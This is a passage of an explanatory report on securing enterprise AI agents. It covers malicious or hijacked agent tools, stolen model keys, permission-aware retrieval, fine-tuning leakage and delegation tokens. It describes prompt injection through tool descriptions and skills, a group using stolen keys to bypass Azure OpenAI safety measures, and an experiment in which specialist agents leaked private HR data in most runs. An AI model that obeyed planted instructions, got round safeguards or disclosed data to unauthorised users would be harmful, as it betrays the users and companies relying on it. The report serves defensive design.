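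The press accounts of Binance's report do not describe the AI tool or explain how the attackers used it, so other companies cannot easily check whether their own tools carry the same risk. If the tool could run commands on colleagues' computers, the attackers may only have needed to instruct it to do so, and the remedy would be narrower permissions. If it passed files or code between engineers, the attackers could have planted malware in them, and the company would need to check what one user's session can send to another. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" could also mean that the attackers altered the tool's software.

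Segal's advice on the fake interview doesn't depend on any of this. Segal recommends that developers run unknown code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards, which works whether or not they notice anything suspicious. Segal also recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report such a mistake. Otherwise, an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Muncaster quotes, wants tighter control over what people can download and run on work laptops, but says developers' machines are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their work.

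### Tools that are malicious or become malicious

An attacker can also get in through software the company installs on purpose. An agent may depend on MCP servers, connectors to outside services, and skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. OpenAI describes these as an agent's supply chain, by analogy with the outside code used in ordinary software.

Agent tools carry an additional risk because they contain text for the model as well as code. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool, which the harness places in the model's input, so a malicious description can influence the model even if it never calls the tool. The risk is greater with a skill because its whole purpose is to direct the model's behavior. A company that installs a malicious skill is in effect carrying out a prompt injection on its own system.

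Some tools are safe when a company approves them but become malicious later. The npm package postmark-mcp, which appeared in 2025, let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. Its publisher had no connection with Postmark but had copied Postmark's code. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, but the next one, in September 2025, added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher. Koi, the security company that discovered it, counted about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package, based on a guess about how many downloads led to real use.

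The invoice assistant could have used such a package to send payment confirmations. The clerk would have noticed nothing, because every message still reached the right supplier. Limiting which network addresses the assistant may contact would not have stopped the hidden copies, since they travelled through Postmark, which the assistant needed to reach anyway.

In other cases, an attacker takes over an honest publisher's account. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway through which a company's applications reach models from different providers. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They had obtained the publishing credentials through a compromised security scanner that the LiteLLM project used in its build process. The malicious code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from the machines where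 it ran. In one version, it ran whenever Python started, even if no application was using LiteLLM. PyPI removed both versions the same day. The recruiting company Mercor confirmed that it was among the victims and said that thousands of companies were affected, a figure that one victim could not easily verify.

Coding agents can add such packages themselves. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, describes a code change, co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that added a malicious npm package to an autonomous trading agent. The package gave hackers access to users' crypto wallets. A human developer could have made the same mistake, but a coding agent can add packages faster than people review them, so repository rules against unapproved packages matter more.

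An attacker may not need to change any software if a supplier holds its customers' credentials. Companies that used Drift, a website chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, gave it access tokens for their Salesforce databases. In August 2025, attackers stole these tokens from Drift's systems and used them to export customers' data over about ten days. Google's threat intelligence team said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler were among the victims.

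The attackers then searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other systems. Customers had often pasted these into support tickets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. A connector that could only read sales records had therefore exposed credentials that might give access to cloud servers and other databases.

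### Why concentrated credentials multiply the damage

Drift was valuable to attackers because it held tokens for hundreds of companies. An orchestrator can create the same problem inside one company. If the invoice assistant's harness holds permanent passwords to all four company systems, anybody who takes over the harness gets all four and can use them even when no clerk has asked for anything.

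Keeping the passwords together also makes each one easier to steal. Suppose the harness uses one connector for each of the four systems, and each connector has a 1% chance of receiving a malicious update in a given year. If the connectors run separately, each with only its own password, every password has a 1% chance of being stolen through its connector. If all four run in the same process, a malicious update to any of them can read all four passwords. Assuming the updates are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, almost four times as high.

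The figures are invented, but the effect grows with the number of packages. A real harness may load hundreds, many of them chosen by the developers of other packages. Even the most harmless connector matters as much to security as the payment tool, because code in either can read the payment password. A gateway such as LiteLLM is especially attractive to thieves because it may hold the keys to every model provider a company uses.

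If each connector runs in its own container with its own credential, taking over one does less damage. In the invoice pipeline, an attacker who took over the contract checker could get one supplier's contract but couldn't pay anyone. Short-lived tokens also help, because a stolen one soon stops working. But the orchestrator must be able to request tokens for its work, so an attacker who controls it can wait for the clerk to start a genuine task, request the tokens that task needs, and use them for something else within their limits.

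### How companies can vet tools and protect secrets

OpenAI recommends a registry of approved tools that records each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. A gateway can then block any use that the registry doesn't allow, even if an agent finds a new tool. The owner should know where the tool came from and be able to switch it off quickly. OpenAI also prefers skills that the organisation maintains itself, with known reviewers and dependencies, to unvetted downloads. Scanning can catch some malicious skills, but attackers can evade it just as they evade filters for prompt injection.

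Approval covers only the version of a tool that the reviewer saw, so the company has to pin the tool, which means fixing the exact version that an agent may use. The strongest method records a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The installer computes the hash of each download and rejects any file that doesn't match. The company also has to pin the packages that the tool depends on, because a malicious update can arrive through them.

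Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to keep reviewing new versions. A company can wait several days before accepting a routine update, which gives other people time to discover malicious code. That delay would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting is a poor rule for urgent fixes, though, and it works only if somebody else is checking the new version in the meantime.

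A digital signature lets the company verify who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Some signatures also record which source code and build system produced the file. Neither kind proves that the code is safe, because a dishonest developer can sign a malicious tool and the signature will still be valid.

A tool that runs on a supplier's server is harder to control, because the company never receives the code and cannot pin it. The harness can instead store a fingerprint of each tool's definition (its name, description and arguments) and check it at every connection. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that is read-only when a company approves it but gains a new write action or destination after an update. The company should block the new action until the tool's owner has reviewed it. But this check misses changes to what a tool does if the server leaves the definition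 the same. The hidden copies in postmark-mcp, for example, required no new argument from the model.

Reviewers also need to consider tools together, because one that seems acceptable on its own can complete the lethal trifecta. OpenAI warns about a tool that runs commands on a computer with unrestricted internet access, since the agent could use it to bypass the limits on all its other tools.

Keeping secrets outside the model's context means passwords and tokens never appear in the text the model reads. When the invoice assistant's model requests a payment, the harness or a separate credential service adds the payment token after the model writes the call. If an injected instruction told the model to print every password, the model would have none in its input to print. But an injected instruction could still make the model request a payment, and the harness or credential service would add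 the token as usual.

The three supply-chain cases show how unevenly these measures work:

| Measure | postmark-mcp | LiteLLM | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Keeps the company on a clean version | Keeps the company on a clean version | No effect, because Drift ran on the supplier's systems |
| Signature | No effect, because the publisher added the malicious line | Can expose the fake versions if it has to match the public source code | No effect, because the tokens were genuine |
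| Registry with a named owner | Helps if the owner notices that Postmark did not publish the package | Probably approves a popular package, but shows where it is in use | Shows quickly which tokens to revoke |
| Secrets outside the model's context | No effect, because the tool itself copied the emails | No effect, because the code read secrets from the machine | No effect, because the supplier stored the tokens |

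The last measure fails in all three cases because it protects secrets from a misled model, and these attackers didn't have to go through the model. A separate credential service would have helped more against the LiteLLM code if it kept long-lived keys off the affected machines. It can also stop issuing tokens as soon as someone discovers a theft. But OpenAI points out that tokens already issued keep working until they expire or the service that accepts them revokes them.

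## Who may use which model, and with what data?

So far, the invoice assistant's harness has sent its requests straight to the model provider. That can work for a company with one assistant, but a company with fifty applications and several providers has to decide which application may use which model, with what data and at what cost. Many companies make these decisions in a model gateway, a service between their applications and their models that checks, routes and records every request.

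### A request through a model gateway

Suppose the contract checker needs a model to compare the packaging supplier's invoice with its contract. The request passes through the gateway as follows:

1. The gateway verifies who is calling. The contract checker presents a short-lived token that identifies the program and the clerk it is working for. OpenAI recommends workload identity for programs, in which the platform that runs a program vouches for it, so nobody has to store a password.
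2. The gateway looks up which models this caller may use. The contract checker has two on its list, a large one at an outside provider and a small one on the company's own servers. The gateway refuses requests for any other.
3. The gateway compares the data with the model. The contract carries the label "confidential", and the outside provider has agreed to the company's terms for confidential data, so the large model is allowed.
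4. The gateway checks the spending limit. Nobody knows the exact cost until the answer is complete, so the gateway reserves the maximum. At invented prices of €4 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and €20 per million of output, a request with 20,000 input tokens and at most 2,000 output tokens can cost €0.12. The gateway refuses if less than that remains of the day's budget.
5. The gateway sends the request to the provider and adds the provider's key, which the contract checker never receives.
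6. The gateway records the caller, the model, the data label, the decision and the cost.

The data check is the least certain of these. The gateway receives text without its history, so it has to rely on a label from the harness or a guess based on the wording. It also has to repeat the check if it switches to another provider during an outage. Otherwise, the contract may go to a company that never agreed to the terms. The gateway controls only the requests that reach it, so the company also has to block direct connections from its network to model providers.

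### Shared and stolen keys

The common alternative is a shared API key, which developers copy into each application. The provider accepts the key from anyone who has it and usually cannot tell which person or program sent a request. The company cannot give the clerk and an engineer different lists of models if both use the same key. It may also hesitate to cancel a leaked key, because every application using it would stop working.

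Thieves can sell such keys. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for access to companies' models, which leave victims with bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google found victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that some reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. One service, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) adds that one attacker supplying the service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. A daily budget for each application would have stopped that traffic early, even without anyone monitoring it.

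Stolen keys can cause harm beyond the bill. In January 2025, Microsoft announced a lawsuit against a group that had used stolen customer keys to bypass the Azure OpenAI service's safety measures and produce harmful images. Those requests would have appeared to come from the customers.

Attackers also look for servers that need no key. In September 2025, Cisco's researchers found more than 1,100 internet-facing servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models, and about a fifth hosted a model that strangers could use. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 such servers. They had counted every address seen over 293 days, many on home connections, so comparing the two figures does not show growth. Nearly half of the servers in the later count offered tool calling, so a stranger might be able to do more than use up computing time.

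Gateways such as LiteLLM have become targets too. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reports that Amazon found AI agents scanning the internet for exposed gateways that hold keys. A gateway installed to protect a company's keys makes them easier to steal if its administration page is left open.

### Models for approved customers only

Model providers set some of the restrictions. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models through its API. For models that could do more damage, a provider may choose which customers get access. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities, to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic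 Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, describes the model as confined to partner and vendor environments with strong access controls.

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of a handful of people in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had taken those details from Mercor, the recruiting company that was also a victim of the LiteLLM attack. Bloomberg reported that the group had kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks.

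Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to EM360Tech. However, the group did not need to enter Anthropic's own network to use the model.

A provider approves organisations, but many of the people who use the model are not employed by them. David Lindner, Contrast Security's security chief, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. If 4,000 people can reach a model and one in a thousand would share it, the provider should expect four leaks. These figures are invented, but they show why carefully selecting 40 companies is not enough.

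An approved customer can reduce the risk by using its own gateway to limit the restricted model to a few named employees, give each contractor a separate identity that expires with the contract, and refuse requests from unapproved environments. Hiding the address adds little protection, because contractors need it for their work and may remember it after they leave.

### Searching only what the user may read

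Permission to use a model does not determine which documents the model may receive. A retrieval system normally converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the passages closest to the question. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing company AI, warns that this search may return sensitive text that the user could not have opened in the original application. The system therefore has to check each passage against the user's permissions, either before the search or after it.

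Suppose the clerk asks what the company pays for packaging. The ten closest passages include seven from the board's negotiation papers, which the clerk isn't allowed to read. If the system filters after the search, it drops those seven and gives the model the other three. Many passages the clerk is allowed to read may rank eleventh or lower, but the search never fetched them, so the clerk gets a thin answer with no sign that anything is missing.

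The usual fix is to fetch more candidates. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) calculates how many times more by dividing the number of passages in the index by the number the user may read, and rounding up. If the clerk may read 30% of the passages in the index, the factor is 10 ÷ 3, rounded up to 4, so the system should fetch 40 candidates to end up with ten readable ones. On average, 12 of the 40 will be readable. But if each candidate independently has a 30% chance of being readable, about one search in five will still find fewer than ten. Real searches can do worse, because a question about a sensitive subject mostly matches restricted documents.

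If the system filters before the search, it looks only among the passages the clerk may read and returns the ten closest of those.

| Design | Passages fetched | Passages the model receives | If the permission check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after a search for ten | 10 | 3 | Seven forbidden passages reach the model |
| Filter after a wider search | 40 | Usually 10 | Many of the forbidden passages, about 28 on average, could reach the model |
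| Filter before the search, using permission labels | 10 | 10 | Forbidden passages compete for the ten places |
| Separate index for each role | 10 | 10 | Forbidden passages appear only if the user reaches the wrong index or someone filed them there |

Separate indexes take more storage because each one needs its own copy of every shared passage. In a small example with three roles, Han and colleagues calculate that separate indexes hold 1.5 times the original data. Their own method groups passages that have identical permissions and copies only some of the groups, up to a storage limit. It answered queries 2.24 to 5.60 times as fast as an earlier method called SIEVE. They also found that filtering afterwards is more efficient when a user may read most of the data, so speed alone is not enough to choose between the methods.

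*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search as "Insufficient alone" for security, because the database has already returned the forbidden text and only one filter keeps it from the model. Its example system checks permission labels during the search and again afterwards, and keeps the most sensitive class of data in a separate store. The second check adds little overhead and catches mistakes in the first.

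Another option is to let a language model judge what a user may see, which saves the work of labelling documents. The *ARBITER* (2025) system did this with 85% accuracy, but its developers concede that it is not ready for deployment. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, cites a confidentiality filter that caught only 74.35% of what it should have when users left out the project's name. An employee could get past such a filter by accident with a vaguely phrased question, whereas a fixed rule about who may open which file does not depend on phrasing.

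Even a correct check of the clerk's permissions can be too narrow. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that when an assistant drafts a reply, everyone who will receive it must have permission to read the retrieved text. If the clerk has the invoice assistant write to the packaging supplier, a competitor's price list would stay out of the model's input because the supplier is not allowed to read it, so a hidden instruction could not extract it from there. But an outside supplier is allowed to read almost nothing in the company's archive, so the rule would leave the assistant little to work with. The paper therefore allows an exception if the user explicitly consents.

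### Permissions that are out of date or too wide

All these filters depend on permissions that someone else maintains. An index usually stores a copy of each document's permissions with every passage, so changing one contract's permissions may require updating hundreds of entries. If the copy is updated every night and the clerk moves to another department in the morning, the assistant can still retrieve supplier contracts for the clerk until that night's update, even though the document system would block the clerk from opening them. A company can close most of this gap by checking permissions in the document system for the few passages about to enter the model's input, which adds a short delay to each answer.

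Wrong labels have a similar effect. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites work in which some retrieval defences became vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were randomly wrong. An old archive could plausibly have that many errors.

Permissions may also be up to date but too broad. An employee may once have shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company because that was the quickest way to send it to three people. This did little harm for years because nobody else knew where the file was, but an assistant that searches by meaning can find it for anyone who asks about pay. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that customers had discovered Copilot could let them read HR documents and the chief executive's emails. Permission-aware retrieval cannot prevent this, because everyone has permission to read the file. The company has to correct the file's sharing settings or exclude whole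 sites from the assistant's searches until someone has reviewed them.

### When Copilot summarised confidential emails

Companies can also label a document to stop AI from processing it, whoever is asking. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a data-loss-prevention rule that blocks Copilot from processing any email or file labelled "Confidential". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that this rule failed because a fault in Microsoft's code let Copilot Chat use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the fault on 21 January 2026, Microsoft published an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

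Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see. That is plausible, since people may read their own sent mail and drafts. But the rule exists to control what the AI processes, and it failed to do so. Sent emails often quote the messages they answer, so Copilot probably processed other people's confidential text too. The fault also meant that an attack like EchoLeak could have stolen more data during those weeks.

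After the fix, Office365ITPros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule worked, but the reply confirmed that a confidential message about the project existed. Any customer can run this test in a few minutes. It has to cover every folder, because a tester who tried only the inbox in January would have found nothing wrong.

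### Why a fine-tuned model cannot keep documents apart

Retrieval leaves documents where they are, with their permissions attached. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a company's documents so that it learns their vocabulary, style and facts. This training spreads what the model learns across millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which belongs to a particular document. When an employee asks a question, there is therefore no list of source documents to check against the employee's permissions.

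Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft explain why the usual protections don't stop a model from revealing information from documents a user isn't allowed to read. An output filter can look for account numbers or known phrases, but a model may paraphrase a pay policy, and the filter cannot detect whether the answer came from a restricted document. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, limits what a model reveals about any single record. But a company's secrets are often spread across hundreds of related records, and enough noise to hide all of them would make the model useless.

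Under one proposed rule, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. By definition, this prevents the model from leaking training documents to people who may not read them, but adding documents can reduce the number of people who may use the model. A model for all staff can learn only from documents that all staff may read, while a model trained on supplier contracts can serve only people cleared for those contracts. Finding the best combination of documents and users is a hard mathematical problem for a large company, so the proposed method takes each existing group of readers, collects everything that group may read, and adds any other people who may read all of it. Microsoft uses a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data.

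### One model, several permission groups

Other researchers try to serve several groups without a complete model for each. Most use adapters, small sets of extra weights that a company trains separately and adds to a shared model when needed. For example, the company can train one adapter only on sales documents and load it only for people who may read them. *AdapterSwap* (2024) tested the idea by measuring perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text. On restricted documents, a Mistral model's perplexity was 1.9 with the right adapter and 28.2 without it.

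*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a person belongs to several groups. With one group active at a time, the separation was nearly complete. On four of five datasets, an auditor could distinguish the active group's training texts from another group's with a score of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Some tests gave weaker results on the fifth dataset, probably because its groups were artificial divisions of similar texts. Instructing a single model in its prompt to respect permissions was ineffective.

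Combining groups was harder. On a set of factual questions, using the right adapter for two groups instead of a wrong one raised accuracy by 59 percentage points when the researchers trained a new adapter on both groups' data. The gain fell to 20 points when they ran two existing adapters together, and to 18 when they merged them. Training an adapter for every combination therefore works best, but ten groups can form up to 1,023 combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real companies to need far fewer.

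*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) divides a company's permission groups into two halves and trains one model on each. To choose the next word, the system compares the two models' scores for each candidate and uses the lower one. If only one model was trained on the packaging supplier's price, the other gives that number a low score, and the pair is unlikely to produce it. For a user who may read the price, the researchers give the other model extra training on that user's documents, so that both models have learned it.

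They tested this on recipes, with each type of dish standing in for a permission group:

| Design | Perplexity on permitted recipes (lower is better) | Attacker's score at identifying secret ingredients (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 0.81 |
| A separate model for each group | 27.9 | Not measured, because each model never saw the other groups' recipes |
| Two balanced models | 16.9 | 0.54 |

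The balanced pair was almost as useful as the unprotected model and leaked much less. But it needs two models for every answer, and it protects a secret only if the secret appears in one half of the data and not the other. A supplier's price that appears in both purchasing and board papers would be exposed unless both sets of papers were in the same half. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 117 million weights each.

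Some designs tie the adapter to a secret key. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a system that loads an adapter trained on the full documents if a request starts with a valid key. Any other request gets an adapter trained on a version with personal details removed. In a test on court cases, an attacker had to pick a person's masked name from 50 candidates. With a model of eight billion weights, the attacker succeeded 52.6% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time, so removing personal details did not remove every clue. As with any other API key, a stolen key gives full access until someone revokes it.

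These designs are beginning to appear in usable software. An open-source IBM project keeps one adapter for each data domain and enforces the access policy when it routes a request. But permissions change much more often than companies retrain models. If a clerk loses access to one contract, a retrieval system can stop using that contract for the clerk the same day. Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, the clerk would lose access to the whole fine-tuned model, or the company would have to train a new one without the contract. Prices, salaries and negotiation papers are therefore better left to retrieval, and fine-tuning is safest with material that every user of the model may read, such as templates and style guides.

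## On whose authority does an agent act?

A payment service can apply the right limits only if it can identify who is making the request. When the invoice assistant submits a transfer, the service may identify the requester as the clerk, a shared company account or the assistant itself, depending on whose credentials the harness uses. Each arrangement gives the assistant different permissions and leaves a different record.

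| Arrangement | What the assistant may do | Whom the payment log names | How to cut the assistant off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's login | Everything the clerk may do | The clerk | Lock the clerk's account |
| A shared service account | Everything that any of its users' tasks require | The shared account | Disable the account for everyone |
| Its own identity, with authority from the clerk | Only what the clerk, the assistant's own rules and the task all allow | The clerk, the assistant and the task | End the task or withdraw the assistant's identity |

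Letting the agent use the clerk's login is the quickest option to set up. But if a hidden instruction causes the agent to make a wrong payment, the log looks as if the clerk made it. OpenAI therefore advises companies to keep agents' identities separate from employees'.

A service account belongs to a program, not a person. Because the assistant uses the same account for every clerk, a trainee allowed to see only one supplier's contract could ask it about all of them. The assistant would then be a confused deputy even without an attacker. The same problem can arise inside a pipeline. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, one speaker described sub-agents that use their orchestrator's credentials, so every request seems to come from the orchestrator. If the contract checker worked this way, it could also make payments.

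With an identity of its own, the assistant can act for the clerk without posing as the clerk. Its permissions are the overlap of three sets:

allowed actions = clerk's authority ∩ assistant's permissions ∩ grant for the task

If the clerk may pay invoices of up to €25,000, the assistant may transfer up to €10,000, and the grant covers today's approved invoices, then the assistant may pay any of those invoices of up to €10,000. This arrangement takes more work because every service has to recognise both the clerk and the assistant. An older system that accepts only a password needs an intermediary that holds the password and checks the delegation first.

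### How a program proves its identity

Giving the assistant a password or API key of its own would achieve little, since any program with a copy could pose as the assistant. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents and recommends workload identity instead. SPIFFE is a widely used standard for workload identity.

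A SPIFFE identifier combines a trust domain, such as the manufacturer, with a path, such as "finance/invoice-assistant". When the assistant starts, a trusted component gathers evidence about it, such as which platform launched it and with what settings. If the evidence matches the company's policy, the component issues a short-lived credential, often with a new private key. The assistant uses the key to prove its identity but never sends it. The system renews the credential automatically.

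The assistant can prove its identity while setting up an encrypted connection, but many company networks have proxies that end one connection and open another. The payment service would then see the proxy's identity instead of the assistant's. Signing each message avoids this, although an attacker who captures a signed message may be able to send it again. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and unique message identifiers to limit these replays.

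### From sign-in to payment

The €8,400 payment to the packaging supplier passes through four steps:

1. The clerk signs in through the company's single sign-on. The resulting token identifies the clerk to the invoice application and opens nothing else.
2. The clerk asks the assistant to process the day's approved invoices. The company's token service checks the clerk's role and issues a task token that names the clerk, the assistant and the job.
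3. The model requests the payment. The harness sends the task token and proof of the assistant's identity to the token service, and asks for a token that works only at the payment service. The token service checks its policy and returns one that names both the clerk and the assistant and expires in five minutes.
4. The payment service checks who signed the token, whether it is for this service, whether it has expired and whether the assistant holds the matching key. It then checks the amount and the account, makes the transfer and logs both names.

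The third step uses OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an internet standard from 2020. In the standard, the task token is the subject token, because it identifies the person for whom the work is done, and the assistant's credential is the actor token. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the clerk. The payment would still go through, but the log would omit the assistant's name, so the company has to choose delegation deliberately.

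A token obtained through token exchange can still be too broad. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the token service issues a general permission to send mail, the mail service can check the token correctly and still deliver the summary to someone else. Similarly, a token that only allows "payments up to €10,000" would let the assistant pay an unapproved invoice. The payment service needs the list of approved invoices, either in the token or from a database that the assistant cannot edit.

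### Tokens that can only become narrower

With token exchange, the harness has to contact the token service every time it needs a narrower token. The Macaroon and Biscuit token formats support attenuation, which means each holder can narrow a token without contacting the service before passing it on, but cannot widen it.

A macaroon does this with a chain of keyed hashes. A keyed hash, written HMAC(key, text), is a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The payment service starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier for the token, and computes a first signature:

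*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

To add the condition "only this supplier", the orchestrator uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only this supplier")

A second condition, "at most €8,400", gives *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "at most €8,400"). The orchestrator passes on the identifier, both conditions and *s*₂. The payment service has *k*, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *s*₂. To remove the €8,400 limit, a recipient would need *s*₁, which is not in the token and can't be worked out from *s*₂.

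Passing on a narrower token restricts only the recipient, since the orchestrator may still have the wider one. Any service that can check a macaroon also holds the secret needed to create one. Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check tokens without being able to issue them. In both formats, a thief can use a copied token within its limits unless one of its conditions ties it to a particular program's key.

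### What MCP and the agent frameworks leave out

MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of a common standard for giving applications limited access. The agent's client obtains a token and presents it to the MCP server, which checks it outside the model. Each token must specify the server it is for, so a malicious server cannot reuse it at another one. But the rules do not require authority to narrow when one agent passes work to another, and they do not provide a full record of the chain back to the clerk.

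These gaps are part of a wider comparison in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026). Its standard is that an agent must be unable to exceed the authority delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The paper derives eight requirements from this standard: a trace back to a person's grant, authority that can only narrow, tokens tied to one program, short lifetimes, automatic key changes, quick revocation, a tamper-evident log, and access decisions made outside the model.

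Three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight requirements by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. They also read MCP's specification, which met some of the requirements in part. None of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the finding is mainly a warning to developers who assume that authorization is already handled.

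No single standard was enough either. For three of the requirements, the paper rates the mechanisms described above as follows:

| Mechanism | Traces authority to a person | Ensures that authority only narrows | Makes a stolen token useless elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Yes | Partly | No |
| SPIFFE | Partly | No | Yes |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| MCP authorization | Partly | No | Partly |

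These ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications, and their tables are inconsistent about whether MCP helps with key changes, revocation and logging. Actual servers may be weaker than the specification allows. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. The survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one authentication flaw.

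The researchers then built a broker of about 160 lines of Python that combines these mechanisms and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with an unrestricted token could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment, while one behind the broker could perform 1.5 on average. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so the broker adds little delay.

The broker also resisted 11 designed attacks and rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. The token rejections are weak evidence, because random guesses have practically no chance against a keyed hash. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. The tests did not use a live model, and the researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product and has not released the broker's code.

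They also report that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it can do this only when the misuse falls outside the delegated authority. If the assistant is authorized to pay the packaging supplier's invoices and a hidden instruction makes it pay a disputed one, the payment is within that authority and the broker has no basis for blocking it.

### Where the IETF draft stands

Kasselman and colleagues' recommendations began as an IETF draft written by people at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The draft describes how to combine SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards without adding a new protocol. One of its firmest rules is that the model must never have access to credentials. But it does not specify how to turn a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions.

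At the July meeting, several participants supported the draft. One opposed it, saying it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft, and its version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, has replaced the one by Kasselman and colleagues, according to a status page last updated on 9 September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but it is not yet a standard and details may change.

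Other proposals already build on it. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), by Carleton of Anthropic, applies the same model to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each agent has an identifier that the platform never reassigns, so an old log entry cannot point to the wrong agent.

### What happens when the requester's identity gets lost

An experiment with ten models shows what can go wrong when one agent asks another for help without passing on the user's identity. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated an employee with few permissions who asks an assistant a harmless planning question. The assistant can read only a public directory, so it asks a specialist HR, finance or security agent for help. The specialist can open the full record, which includes four private fields that the employee is not allowed to see. The researchers put a unique marker in each private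 field to help trace leaks.

The specialist received the question without the employee's identity or permissions. Its instructions were to favour complete answers and to trust the assistant as a colleague. The specialist disclosed private information in 73 of 90 runs, and the assistant passed it on to the employee in 70 of them, or 78% of all runs.

The specialist also had a tool for asking the assistant questions, which would have returned the employee's verified identity and permissions. Agents used it in six runs, always after opening the private record, and asked only business questions, such as which fiscal year applied. A way to check permissions is therefore of little use if the model has to choose to use it.

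Each model leaked data in anywhere from one to all nine of its runs. The agents also protected some kinds of data better than others. HR specialists never disclosed pay, but revealed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs. A filter that searched for the exact markers would have caught only 32 of the 70 leaks, because agents often paraphrased the information.

In the repaired version, software outside the model attached the employee's identity, the record in question and a list of permitted fields to each request. A check rejected any request without them. No private information leaked in any of 20 runs. In one run, the assistant failed three times to make a valid request to the finance specialist, so it answered from the public directory and named the project's owner.

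The two leak rates are not directly comparable, because the repaired test used a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the original ten. With only 20 runs, the result is also consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 16%. Software now supplied the list of permitted fields, but the specialist could still read the whole record and was only instructed to respect the list. A database that returned only the permitted fields would protect the other fields even if an attacker controlled the specialist's model.

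### When two agents share one limit

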